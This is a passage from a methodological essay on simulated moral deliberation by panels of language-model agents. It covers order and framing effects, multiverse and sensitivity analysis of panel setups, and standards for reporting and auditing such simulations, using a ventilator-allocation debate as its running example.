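The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make many moral intuitions unreliable. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) sets out the argument: judgments that change with wording or order are unreliable, many moral intuitions change in this way, and we ought to know it. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that we need support from other beliefs to be justified in holding those intuitions.

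Demaree-Cotton replies that the size of the effect matters. If 88% of people accept a claim in one order and 66% in the other, the order seems to change the answers of about 22%, while the other 78% would have answered the same either way. Across 30 significant effects from earlier experiments, an average of 80% would have answered the same either way. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unreliable belief has a 45% chance of being wrong, so Demaree-Cotton concludes that the evidence does not show that people's moral judgments are unreliable.

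This calculation can understate the problem because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the boxcar experiment, the difference between 24% and 45% shows that order decided the answer for at least 21% of people. But it could have decided the answer for 69%, if 45% would call the acts equal only in one order and another 24% only in the other. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) therefore tested the same people under different framings, and reports that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgments.

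Several incidental choices may also act at once. If each of three had an independent 20% chance of deciding an answer, only 51% of answers would be unaffected by all three. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry and notes that nobody had tested how such effects combine. A simulated panel depends on many more than three choices, so their combined effect could be large even if each has a small effect.

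Another reply is that order may matter for good reasons. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish updating effects, in which an earlier item changes the response to a later one, from cases in which the order still matters after people have seen everything. They point out that an updating effect isn't by itself a sign of unreliability, since people may have learned something from the earlier item. A principle that rejected every judgment sensitive to order would also count against memory, perception and careful reasoning. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, similarly objects that rules requiring people to abandon beliefs with suspect origins tend to lead to doubt about everything.

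When GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict it had just read from Claude in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, it may have learned from Claude's reasons. If the agents instead vote after reading every speech, and their votes still depend on the order of the speeches, new information can't explain the difference. Learning is also less likely to explain why order affected the philosophers' verdicts, since 77% of them already knew the boxcar cases and probably learned little from seeing one before the other.

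Rini suggests in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that philosophers with settled views would remember them, so the order of presentation may sway only those who neither have nor claim a settled view. But in the 2015 experiment, order affected philosophers who reported stable opinions no less than it affected the others.

If order effects weaken a human committee's judgment, they weaken a simulated panel's too, so it is no defense of the panel that people are also subject to them. The designer also has less of an excuse than a hospital for not knowing whether the order changed the verdict, because a simulated debate can be rerun in another order, while a human committee will remember its first meeting. This difference matters because Sinnott-Armstrong's argument depends partly on what we ought to know.

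### The verdict as the result of a fair procedure

A coin toss can settle a dispute fairly even though a second toss might go the other way. Similarly, a panel's verdict could be legitimate because of how the panel reached it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) notes that researchers who study organizations distinguish the perceived fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its outcome. People often accept a decision they dislike because they had a proper hearing.

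On this procedural view, a verdict's dependence on speaking order is harmless if the designer drew the order at random, but it discredits the verdict if the designer chose the order to favor the lottery. Substantive choices can do more damage than incidental ones. For example, leaving out the disability-rights advocate denies a hearing to people with a great deal to lose.

A human who accepts an unwelcome vote gives something up in return for having been heard, but a persona has nothing to give up and no interests for the procedure to respect. The patients do have interests, but they weren't in the debate, so treating six personas equally is fair to patients only if the personas represent them.

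Some evidence suggests that agents can stand in for particular people. *Scaling public input on AI policy* cites work by Gudiño and colleagues (2024) in which agents predicted individuals' policy choices better than political orientation did. But when Jang and colleagues compared demographic groups in Korean surveys, their personas matched the direction of the difference between groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that simulated deliberation differs in kind from real deliberation, because language models neither start with different perspectives nor develop them. Even perfect predictions of how people would vote wouldn't give anyone permission to vote on their behalf.

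A better defense compares the panel to an arbitrator, who is useful because they have no stake in the dispute. Patients' representatives could agree in advance to let a simulated panel choose among several acceptable ventilator rules. The procedure might then be fair, but its fairness would come from their agreement, and they would need to know how the designer had set up the panel before agreeing. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) urges caution even about using language models to support human deliberation, because doing so always involves some trade-off with legitimacy. Handing the whole deliberation to the models would seem to need a stronger justification.

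### The verdict as evidence

Hospitals usually consult ethicists to find out what they should do, not just to settle an argument. If a panel's verdict is evidence of what is right, its weight depends on how much more often the panel recommends an option when it is the better one than when it is not. An incidental choice in the setup can lower that weight. In an invented example, a hospital thinks before the debate that a lottery is as likely as not to be the best rule.

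| When the lottery's supporter speaks | Lottery wins if it is best | Lottery wins if it isn't | Hospital's confidence after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Last | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| First or last, hospital doesn't know which | 75% | 45% | 63% |

The confidence in each row is the chance of a win if the lottery is best, divided by the sum of the two chances. A win is weak evidence when the supporter speaks first, because the lottery would probably have won even if it were not best, and stronger evidence when the supporter speaks last. Dependence on speaking order therefore makes a verdict weaker evidence but not always worthless, and a hospital that knows the order can allow for it.

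When the dependence is substantive, as when a new legal argument changes the verdict, the earlier verdict loses weight because it ignored something relevant, but the later one may deserve more confidence.

Nobody can fill in the two middle columns for a real moral question, because there is no answer key. If a judgment changes with the order, it must be wrong in at least one order, but it could also stay the same and be wrong every time. Stability tests can therefore reduce confidence in a verdict or remove one reason to doubt it, but they can't show that the panel reliably reaches the right verdict.

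Human ethicists have no answer key either, and it would be odd to ignore their advice. They are worth listening to partly because they have dealt with patients, can answer questions about their reasons, and sometimes agree despite very different lives. Six personas on one base model offer much less of this. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which is about checking claims against sources, points out that debate among copies of a model may not help when the copies all share the same limits in handling the evidence. They can produce a fluent explanation for a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

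The hospital can partly check a verdict by checking the reasons for it. A lawyer can find out whether English law forbids withdrawing a ventilator to give it to someone else, and a logician can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A verdict that rests on a false legal claim loses its support, however stable it was. But once the hospital has checked the reasons itself, the panel's vote adds little to them.

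### The output as a map of arguments

If the reasons matter more than the verdict, a designer might collect arguments instead of seeking a reliable verdict. Zohny takes this exploratory approach with ADEPT. Its measures of success include the variety of its justifications and its sensitivity to who is on the panel, and Zohny describes its outputs as provocations for human reflection. Jang and colleagues also propose using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments. They distinguish this use from simulating a public and think it needs different tests.

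The best argument for this approach is that an objection's merit doesn't depend on its source. If a persona points out that a prognosis score may underrate disabled patients, the hospital can investigate the score without knowing who spoke first. Even a verdict that changes with the panel can help, because it shows which considerations matter to which moral views.

The map also depends on the setup. When Zohny replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist, arguments from faith and caring relationships became less prominent, and legal duties and rights became more prominent. Incidental choices can also hide arguments, for example when a debate ends early or an agent repeats the previous speaker instead of raising its own point.

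Dependence on the setup does less harm to a list of arguments than to a verdict. When two runs recommend opposite rules, the hospital has no clear recommendation, but it can still combine their different arguments into a longer list. An argument that appears in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent runs. More runs won't uncover an argument that the base model never produces, so the designer would need other models, and people who know the subject, to look for what is missing.

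A longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. Zohny found that the care ethicist cited two studies inaccurately to support its claims. In the second debate, the consequentialist valued the lottery's wider benefits at about 75 years of healthy life but gave no data for the figure. Zohny calls this reasoning "adaptively convenient". Someone has to check such claims before the hospital can use them, and checking hundreds of entries could take longer than a committee meeting.

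A designer taking the exploratory approach also has no reason to announce a winner. Readers of ADEPT's summary may remember "four votes to two" better than any of the arguments. If the hospital then adopts the lottery because it won, the hospital is using the vote as a verdict, and the effects of speaking order and wording matter again.

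## How can the effect of every design choice be measured together?

Most experiments on debate among language models change one design choice and hold the others fixed. Ye and colleagues, for example, tested persona layout, the description of the game and the format of the agents' memory in separate comparisons. Experiments like these can't show whether one choice alters the effect of another, such as whether speaking order matters only in short debates. They also make the choices hard to rank, because one study measures the effect of wording and another measures the effect of order on a different question.

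A multiverse analysis addresses both problems. It runs a study under every defensible combination of design choices and reports all the results.

### Where the method comes from

Sara Steegen and three colleagues named the method in 2016 in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, a paper about data analysis rather than simulation. They re-examined a claim that fertility over the menstrual cycle affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. Testing this requires deciding which days count as fertile, who counts as single and whom to exclude. They combined reasonable options for each decision into 120 analyses of the first sample, and only 7 gave a statistically significant result.

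*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced a plot that orders the estimates from all the analyses from lowest to highest, with a column of marks under each estimate to show which options produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that option probably affects the result. The paper's main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and his coauthors found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyze the data, with estimates ranging from about one death fewer to 12 more. Most estimates pointed in the claimed direction, but only 37 analyses clearly supported the claim.

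*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a guide for computational social science, divides the work into four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives, drop implausible or invalid combinations, and run the rest. One of its examples tests whether countries that trade more with China publish more news about it. All the estimates from 144 combinations were positive, though some were too uncertain to rule out no effect, so the direction of the result was more dependable than its size.

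Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did something similar with simulated survey respondents. One experiment compared the simulated answers from 252 configurations with the answers of 85 real people, and configurations that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. A second experiment repeated a published simulation with 66 configurations, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried only one configuration could have concluded that the simulation worked well or badly, depending on which one they chose.

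No published study appears to have run a full multiverse analysis of a simulated moral debate. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) combined three forms of each question with two orders of the options and repeated each combination ten times, but its 22 models answered alone. Sachdeva and van Nuenen came closest by varying the models, protocol, speaking order and instructions in debates, though not in every combination. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* acknowledges that it covered only two-agent debates and relied mainly on two models.

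### One question, 72 setups

A designer could run a multiverse analysis of Zohny's ventilator case with the following choices.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Zohny's first panel, or the second | 2 |
| Persona wording | Three paraphrases that scholars have accepted as equivalent | 3 |
| Base model | Three models with different default stances | 3 |
| Speaking order | Disability-rights advocate first, or last | 2 |
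| Stopping rule | After two rounds, or after five | 2 |

These choices make 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 setups, or 720 debates at ten runs each. If every agent ranks the options at the end, the software can apply three voting rules to the same rankings. That gives 216 results, one for each combination of setup and voting rule, without running the models again. This assumes that the agents would have ranked the options the same way under each rule.

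Testing the stopping rule can also take little extra computation. If the agents cast a private ballot after round two and continue to round five, each debate gives a result for both rules, so 360 debates are enough. This works only if the ballot stays out of the transcript and the agents don't know when the debate will end. Because the two results share their first two rounds, the designer has to analyze them as a pair.

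Some combinations may be impossible. If the designer added a speaking order that starts with the legal adviser, the panel without a legal adviser could not use it. Cummins had a similar problem, because some models have a temperature setting and others have a reasoning effort setting.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a single question, since Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran far more debates than this, although theirs had only two or three agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an even larger experiment on whether agents would claim a reward early. It tested each of eight models under 64 conditions, for a total of 84,540 runs.

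### How much does each choice explain?

The designer can compare the choices by calculating how much of the variation between setups each choice explains. Suppose there are only two models and two speaking orders, and the lottery's chance of winning is as follows.

| | Advocate first | Advocate last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

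The four chances differ from the overall average of 0.55 by 0.35, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.35. Their variance, the average of the squared differences, is 0.0925. The averages for the two models each differ from 0.55 by 0.3, so their variance is 0.09. The averages for the two orders each differ from 0.55 by 0.05, so their variance is 0.0025. The model therefore accounts for about 97% of the variance between setups, and the order for about 3%.

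These percentages are first-order sensitivity indices:

first-order index = variance of the averages for each option / variance of all setups

According to *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), which is about biochemical models, the first-order index gives the expected reduction in variance from fixing one input. These indices add up to at most 1, and to less if the choices interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another.

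For example, one model might tend to adopt a verdict it has just read, as GPT-4.1 did, while another tends to avoid it, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Letting the advocate speak first could then help the lottery on one model and hurt it on the other:

| | Advocate first | Advocate last |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The lottery still averages 0.6 when the advocate speaks first and 0.5 when the advocate speaks last, so speaking order has little effect on average. Its first-order index is about 5%, compared with 47% for the model. The interaction between model and order accounts for the remaining variance, about 48%.

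A total index includes a choice's interactions as well as its separate effect:

total index = 1 − (variance of the averages for each combination of the *other* choices / variance of all setups)

The total index for speaking order is about 53%, ten times its first-order index, and the model's is about 95%. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between speaking order and the model. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that an input has little influence if its *total* index is close to zero. It would therefore be a mistake to drop speaking order from the analysis because its first-order index is low.

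The usual calculation assumes that the designer can combine the options freely. If some combinations are impossible, the designer can drop them and use Shapley effects instead, which *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) describes as a way to divide the variance even when the inputs depend on one another.

Neither index measures the total variance. If the four chances in the first example were 0.585, 0.575, 0.525 and 0.515, the model would still account for 97% of the variance, but the lottery would be slightly more likely than not to win in every setup. The designer should therefore report the range of results alongside the indices.

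### Separating setups from chance

The lottery either wins or loses each run, so verdicts vary even within one setup. If the lottery's chance of winning is *p*, the variance between runs of the same setup is *p*(1 − *p*). In the first example, this averages 0.155 over the four setups, and the variance between setups is 0.0925. For a single verdict from a randomly chosen setup, chance therefore accounts for 63% of the variance, the model for 36% and the order for 1%.

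The model can thus account for 97% of the variance in one calculation and 36% in another, and both figures are correct. The lower figure comes from treating the random seed (the number that determines a program's random draws) as another input, an approach described in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020). *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) mentions the alternative of averaging over the random draws before calculating the indices. A hospital that will hold only one debate needs to know the share of variance due to chance, while a designer comparing setups may prefer to leave it out.

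Ten runs are too few to measure precisely the lottery's chance of winning in a given setup. Suppose its true chance is 60% in all 72 setups, so that no design choice has any effect. The lottery would still lose most of its ten runs in about 12 setups and tie in about another 14. A specification curve of these results would slope upward, making the lottery appear more likely to win in some setups than in others.

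The designer can check for this by shuffling the 720 verdicts among the setups and recalculating the variance between setups. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much variance chance alone would produce. Simonsohn and colleagues use a similar test, shuffling the names of the hurricanes and rerunning every analysis.

Comparisons that pool many setups are more reliable. Each speaking order covers 360 debates, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 percentage points. With still larger samples, averages barely vary by chance. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) repeated a set of 10,000 simulated conversations with ten different seeds, and the rate of hedging had a standard deviation of only 0.31 percentage points across seeds. This is little evidence that a single conversation is predictable,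 because the average of 10,000 coin tosses is also steady.

### Reading the result

In an invented set of results, each setup's verdict is the option that won most of its runs:

- Model A chooses the lottery in all 24 of its setups.
- Model B chooses it in 16, and rejects it only when the advocate speaks last and the personas use the second or third wording.
- Model C chooses it in 6, and only when the advocate speaks first on the second panel.

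The lottery wins in 46 of the 72 setups, or 64%. The designer can find which choice changes the verdict most often by comparing every pair of setups that differ in only one choice.

| Choice | Pairs compared | Pairs with different verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72 | 36 | 50% |
| Speaking order | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| Panel | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Persona wording | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| Stopping rule | 36 | 0 | 0% |

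These percentages are easier to explain to a hospital than sensitivity indices, but a fall in the lottery's support from 51% to 49% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. They also don't reflect a fall from 90% to 60%, because the lottery still wins. A designer who reports both measures can see whether verdicts change because support shifts a lot or because the vote was close.

The designer should also report the smallest change that would reverse the official verdict. If the official debate used model B with the second wording and the advocate speaking first, putting the advocate last would defeat the lottery. If it used model A on the second panel with the advocate first, defeating the lottery would take at least two changes, such as switching to model C and putting the advocate last. A reversal from speaking order alone is more troubling than one that requires a different panel, because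 speaking order is an incidental choice.

Some setups may fail to produce a verdict. In Linde and colleagues' example of classifying politicians' statements, one language model gave no usable answer for more than half of the texts, and the missing answers were spread unevenly across the political parties. Unreadable ballots on a moral panel can be just as uneven, so the designer should count setups without a verdict separately. Leaving them out could make the verdict look more stable than it is.

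### Saving debates

A fractional design runs a carefully chosen part of the multiverse. Panel, speaking order and stopping rule have two options each, which makes eight combinations. The designer could keep these four:

- First panel, advocate first, two rounds
- First panel, advocate last, five rounds
- Second panel, advocate first, five rounds
- Second panel, advocate last, two rounds

Using only four combinations of panel, order and stopping rule, each with all nine pairings of wording and model, gives 36 setups and reduces the number of debates from 720 to 360. Each panel still appears equally often with each order and each stopping rule, so the designer can compare the average effects of these three choices.

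Testing only some of the combinations can make an interaction between choices look like the effect of a single choice. Suppose the panel has no effect, and speaking order matters only in short debates. After two rounds, the lottery wins 80% of runs if the advocate spoke first and 40% if the advocate spoke last. After five rounds, it wins 60% either way. In the four combinations above, the lottery averages 70% on the first panel and 50% on the second, so the panel appears to make a difference of 20 percentage points. Such an interaction is plausible, since the effect of speaking order faded over the course of the political debates by Bandaru and colleagues.

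Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of setups when there are too many to run them all. This avoids building a particular confound into the design, though a small sample may happen to pair an option with one model more often than with another. Linde and colleagues favor a "mini-multiverse" limited to the most important choices, selected in advance. To find those choices, the designer could use Morris screening, which needs relatively few runs and changes one choice at a time from several starting points. For the ventilator case, running all 72 setups is probably feasible, and a fractional design would be more useful with ten or more choices.

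### Who decides which setups are defensible?

The designer can influence the result by choosing what goes into the multiverse. Adding a second version of model A that behaves identically would raise the lottery's share from 46 of 72 setups (64%) to 70 of 96 (73%) without any new evidence. The sensitivity indices also depend on which options are included. The base model could look unimportant or decisive, depending on how much the defaults of the three chosen models differ.

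Including more setups doesn't solve the problem. Linde and colleagues discuss a multiverse of 3.6 billion analyses, which a critic faulted for burying good analyses among inferior ones. They also describe the opposite error, in which a researcher calculates the average of a huge data set a million times, leaving out a different ordinary data point each time. The results would agree almost perfectly, but they wouldn't show the effect of the decisions that matter.

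Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, whose distinction Linde and colleagues adopt, put options in the same multiverse if they answer the same question and there is no reason to prefer one to another. Paraphrases of a persona could meet this condition. Zohny's two panels probably don't, because they represent different moral views and therefore answer different questions. If so, the designer should draw a separate specification curve for each panel, with 36 setups on each. Base models are harder to classify because nobody knows which one reasons best about a moral question. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend separate analyses for uncertain cases as well.

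Careful researchers can disagree about what to include. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that drew specification curves from the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of technology. One team concluded that any association was small, while the other looked specifically at girls and social media and found a substantial negative one. Simonsohn and colleagues expect such disagreements and argue that the curves at least help show where the disagreements come from. If two designers reach different verdicts about ventilators, readers can check whether the designers accepted different setups or highlighted different results from the same setups.

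As with paraphrases of a persona, independent reviewers, ideally including people who disagree about the lottery, should approve the list of setups before any debate runs. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) also recommends registering the list in advance, with the reasons for rejecting other combinations.

The approved setups need not all count equally. Readers may take "the lottery won in 64% of setups" to mean that the lottery has a 64% chance of being right. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this "illusion of probability" and the alternative of treating every result from a justified setup as possible, however rarely it occurs. But a hospital could hardly act on this if one odd setup out of 72 counted as much as the other 71. Reporting the lottery's share for each model separately (24 of 24, 16 of 24 and 6 of 24) would be more useful, because readers who distrust a model could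 ignore its results.

### Stable verdicts and sound ones

A multiverse analysis measures only whether a verdict is stable, meaning that it survives changes to the setup. As Linde and colleagues write, "robustness is not equivalent to certainty," and a stable verdict can still be unsound if true premises and good reasons don't support it.

A model that reaches the same verdict in every setup may only be repeating its default answer. In the invented results, model A looks like the most dependable of the three because it chose the lottery in all 24 of its setups. But if it also chooses the lottery in 98 of 100 answers without a persona, its default may have decided every debate, and the hospital would learn little more from the 24 verdicts than from one direct question. If all three models had the same default, the lottery could win in all 72 setups even if the arguments had no effect. There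 would then be no variance between setups, so the sensitivity indices could not be calculated, and the analysis would not show that the models were responsible. Short and colleagues warn of a related problem in data analysis, where results can agree because the analyses have so much in common.

Measuring each model's default in advance helps identify this kind of stability. The designer can also add a few setups in which the verdict *ought* to change. For example, the scenario could state that running the lottery takes two days and that most patients would die before it finished. If the lottery still wins in nearly every setup, its stability is a fault. This test requires only agreement that the new fact is a strong reason against the lottery, not an answer to the original moral question.

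An unstable verdict may still be right. When the reasons for two ventilator rules are almost equally strong, a small shift in emphasis can change the verdict, and either rule may be acceptable. Instability can also show the designer what to improve. Steegen and colleagues argue that a wide spread of results often points to gaps in theory or measurement, and that better definitions can reduce the number of defensible alternatives. If the Kantian persona's vote depends on which paraphrase the designer uses, Kant scholars may be able to agree on a more precise description. That would make the persona more consistent but wouldn't settle whether it is right about ventilators.

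## What should a report on a simulated deliberation disclose?

Readers can judge whether a verdict is stable only if the designer reports how the panel worked and what happened in every test. Researchers who build agent-based models have faced the same problem for decades. They simulate a society, a market or an animal population as many individual agents that follow rules, and study what the agents do together.

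### Lessons from agent-based modeling

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recount in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some published findings came from software bugs. Papers often left out details that others needed to rebuild a model. In 2006, ecological modelers therefore proposed a standard format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which they revised in 2010 and 2020. The current version, in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020), has seven elements, most of which have a counterpart on a moral panel.

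| ODD element | In an agent-based model | On a moral panel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question, and the observed patterns that the model should reproduce | The claim that the verdict should support, and the tests it should pass |
| Entities, state variables and scales | The agents, what can vary about them, and the time and space covered | The seats, each agent's current position, and the number of rounds |
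| Process overview and scheduling | Who does what, and in what order | The protocol |
| Design concepts | Which behavior the modeler imposes and which arises from the agents' decisions, among other things | Whether a persona's prompt fixes its vote |
| Initialization | The starting state | Opening positions |
| Input data | Data from outside the model | Hospital guidelines, or surveys used to write personas |
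| Submodels | The equations or rules behind each process | The prompts and the base model |

Modelers tended to describe the story they had in mind and leave out what their code did. Grimm and colleagues suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". A panel's designer might write that the agents "deliberate until they reach consensus", even though the software stops after four rounds and, if the agents still disagree, returns the first agent's answer.

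A full ODD description of a typical model takes five to ten pages, so the 2020 version adds a template for a short summary. It also encourages modelers to explain why they made each choice. But *VISA* (2026) cites earlier findings that many model descriptions remained incomplete after ODD became available, partly because prose can be interpreted in different ways.

The comparison fails in the last row of the table. A rule such as "move house if fewer than 30% of your neighbors are like you" works the same way on any computer, but an instruction not to treat consequences as decisive works only through the base model and may have different effects in different models. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that the mechanism behind a language-model agent's decisions lies in weights that researchers can't inspect. *ODD+LLM* (2026) adds five blocks to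 ODD for simulations that use language models, including a record for each place where the software calls one. It also reviews 28 simulations to find where someone rebuilding them would have to guess.

Even a complete record may not let anyone repeat the debate if the panel used a hosted model. Such a model runs only on its developer's computers, and the developer can change or withdraw it. The designer can save every transcript and run the panel on an open-weight model as well, whose files anyone can keep. Later researchers could then repeat at least that version, though its defaults may differ from the original model's.

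### Verification, validation and matching several patterns

Modelers distinguish verification, which checks that a program does what its designer intended, from validation, which checks that it represents its target accurately enough for its purpose. Confirming that no agent saw another's secret ballot is verification. Larooij and Törnberg also count tests of internal consistency, such as sensitivity analysis, as verification. By that standard, if a ventilator lottery wins in all 72 setups of a multiverse analysis, the result passes a demanding verification test but does not validate the panel.

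Agent-based modelers often validate a model by comparing it with several observed patterns at once. Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so one match is weak evidence. If a wrong model had a 30% chance of matching each of four independent patterns, it would have less than a 1% chance of matching all four.

This is less reliable for language models because their training data may describe the patterns, a problem Larooij and Törnberg call data leakage. For example, a simulated group that becomes more utilitarian after a discussion, as human groups do, may be reproducing what the base model learned from psychology papers.

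### What reviews found

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations of human social behavior that used language-model agents. Subjective validation, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable, was the main method in 22 of them and the only method in 15. Some researchers asked a language model to judge. About half the studies included an objective comparison with outside evidence, which is an improvement on older agent-based models. Most of the studies relied on a single run. One person classified all the studies, so the counts may contain errors.

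The tests also often failed to match the purpose of the simulation. For example, showing that the agents write like real users does little to validate a study of how a platform's algorithm affects its users. The designer of a simulated moral panel would make the same mistake by asking ethicists only whether the transcript resembles a real committee meeting.

The expense of model calls explains some of the missing repeat runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a fairly simple simulation with 100 agents needs 100,000 calls to a language model per run. ADEPT needs about 19 calls per debate (an opening statement, a rebuttal and a ballot from each of six agents, plus the summary), so 720 debates would take fewer than 14,000. ADEPT's prompts are longer, but running a small panel only once is still much harder to justify.

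Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, propose limits on what researchers may claim from such simulations. They are mainly concerned that language models behave like an "average persona", with too little variety. In one number-choosing game, GPT-4 favored the same popular numbers as people did, but picked the others much less often than people did. Most of the 21 studies they reviewed compared simulated behavior with real data, but fewer than half checked its variance, and most of those found less variance than among people. They recommend reporting variance alongside the average and, where variance is too low, limiting claims to broad patterns in group behavior.

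Suppose nurses rate a ventilator rule from 0 to 10, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 16% of nurses rate it below 3. Simulated nurses with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 would almost never rate it that low. The simulated panel would represent the typical nurse but leave out the strong objectors, who might have had the most to say.

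### The Social Simulation Audit Card

Ye and colleagues developed TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) to help researchers match their claims to their evidence. It is a checklist of choices to vary, sorted into design-level changes, such as a different base model, and representation-level changes, such as a new persona layout. TRAILS leaves out how researchers measure the outcome, so a panel's designer should add the counting rule and any judge model to the list.

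Researchers also decide whether each choice is context-relevant, which means that it has a meaningful counterpart in human behavior or social theory for the claim in question. This distinction resembles the one between substantive and incidental choices, but the two can classify the same choice differently. Speaking order affects human committees, so it is relevant to a claim about how committees behave, but not to a claim about which ventilator rule has the best moral support, because nobody could cite it as a reason for a rule.

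The Social Simulation Audit Card, which Ye and colleagues designed for use with TRAILS, has five steps:

1. State the claim, its intended use, and what must stay the same for it to survive.
2. Classify each change by its TRAILS category and its relevance.
3. Register the changes, models, number of runs and pass criterion before looking at any results.
4. Report the effect of each change and whether the claim met the criterion.
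5. Limit the claim to what the audit supports.

The audit has one of four outcomes. A claim is *robust* if it meets the criterion under every change tested and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if irrelevant choices substantially change the conclusion. If the tests were too few or too imprecise, the outcome is *inconclusive*.

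Two audits by Ye and colleagues show why the criterion matters. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 6.2 percentage points. They couldn't say whether this was too much without a stated tolerance. They also audited the claim that their simulated social network produced echo chambers. Persona layout changed how strongly agents with the same views clustered, but the audit was inconclusive because no criterion specified how much clustering makes an echo chamber.

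Claims that explain a mechanism need stronger audits than exploratory claims, and claims that guide policy, such as advice to a hospital, need the strongest. The card below covers the claim that Zohny's panel recommends the weighted lottery. Its first three entries are a proposed plan, and the fourth gives the published results.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this scenario, the panel recommends the weighted lottery over the other three rules. A hospital would use this as advice. The lottery must remain the winner. |
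| Classification | Panel membership: design, relevant. Persona wording: representation, irrelevant. Speaking order and number of rounds: design, irrelevant. Base model: design, relevance disputed. |
| Plan | Run the 72 setups from the multiverse analysis. On each model, the lottery must win most runs in at least 22 of 24 setups. The plan doesn't test temperature, question wording or the list of options. |
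| Results so far | The lottery won 4–2 on both panels, with one run each on o3. |
| Outcome | Inconclusive |

If the 72 setups gave the invented results used earlier, the outcome would be implementation-sensitive, because speaking order and persona wording decided the verdict on model B. The designer might want to restrict the claim to model A, where it would count as robust because that model always chose the lottery. It would be reasonable to test this narrower claim with new runs, but the original claim still failed. If the lottery had instead won in every setup on the second panel and lost in every setup on the first, the claim would be scope-limited.

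### Validation without a right answer

A designer can validate parts of a simulated deliberation, even though nobody can check its moral verdict against the correct one. For example, Kant scholars could judge from the Kantian persona's speeches and vote whether it represents its view faithfully. Larooij and Törnberg note that it is rarely clear how a particular agent ought to behave, and that researchers often settle for asking whether its behavior is believable. Believability is a low standard for a model trained to write fluently. Scholars may also disagree about how a Kantian should vote, and a persona may faithfully represent a mistaken theory.

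No-peer controls can show whether the agents influenced one another, but not whether the reasons were good. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measure four features of the discussion in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. Each agent states a position from −2 to 2 in every round, and a judge model scores the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

- *Engagement* is the average size of the agents' changes of position, weighted by the scores for their reasoning.
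- *Responsiveness* is how often agents move closer to the others' previous average position, with the same weighting.
- *Influence asymmetry* is 0 if all agents attract the others equally and 1 if a single agent does all the attracting.
- *Balance* is high if disagreement narrows gradually, and low if it collapses in one round or keeps growing and shrinking.

The formula for balance is

(1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (rounds − 2))

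Here, a fall means a decrease in the standard deviation of the agents' positions. If the standard deviation goes from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and then 0.4 over four rounds, balance is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67. If it drops straight from 1.6 to 0.4 and stays there, balance is 0.

Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately spoiling debates. Making agents dogmatic, for example, lowered engagement by 81% and affected the other measures much less. People then read pairs of debates about city planning or politics and chose the one with better deliberation. The four measures combined matched their choices 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 56 to 63% for a judge model and 51 to 57% for a measure of whether the agents reached consensus. On exam questions that most agents first got wrong, 74% of high-scoring debates recovered the right answer, compared with 40% of low-scoring ones.

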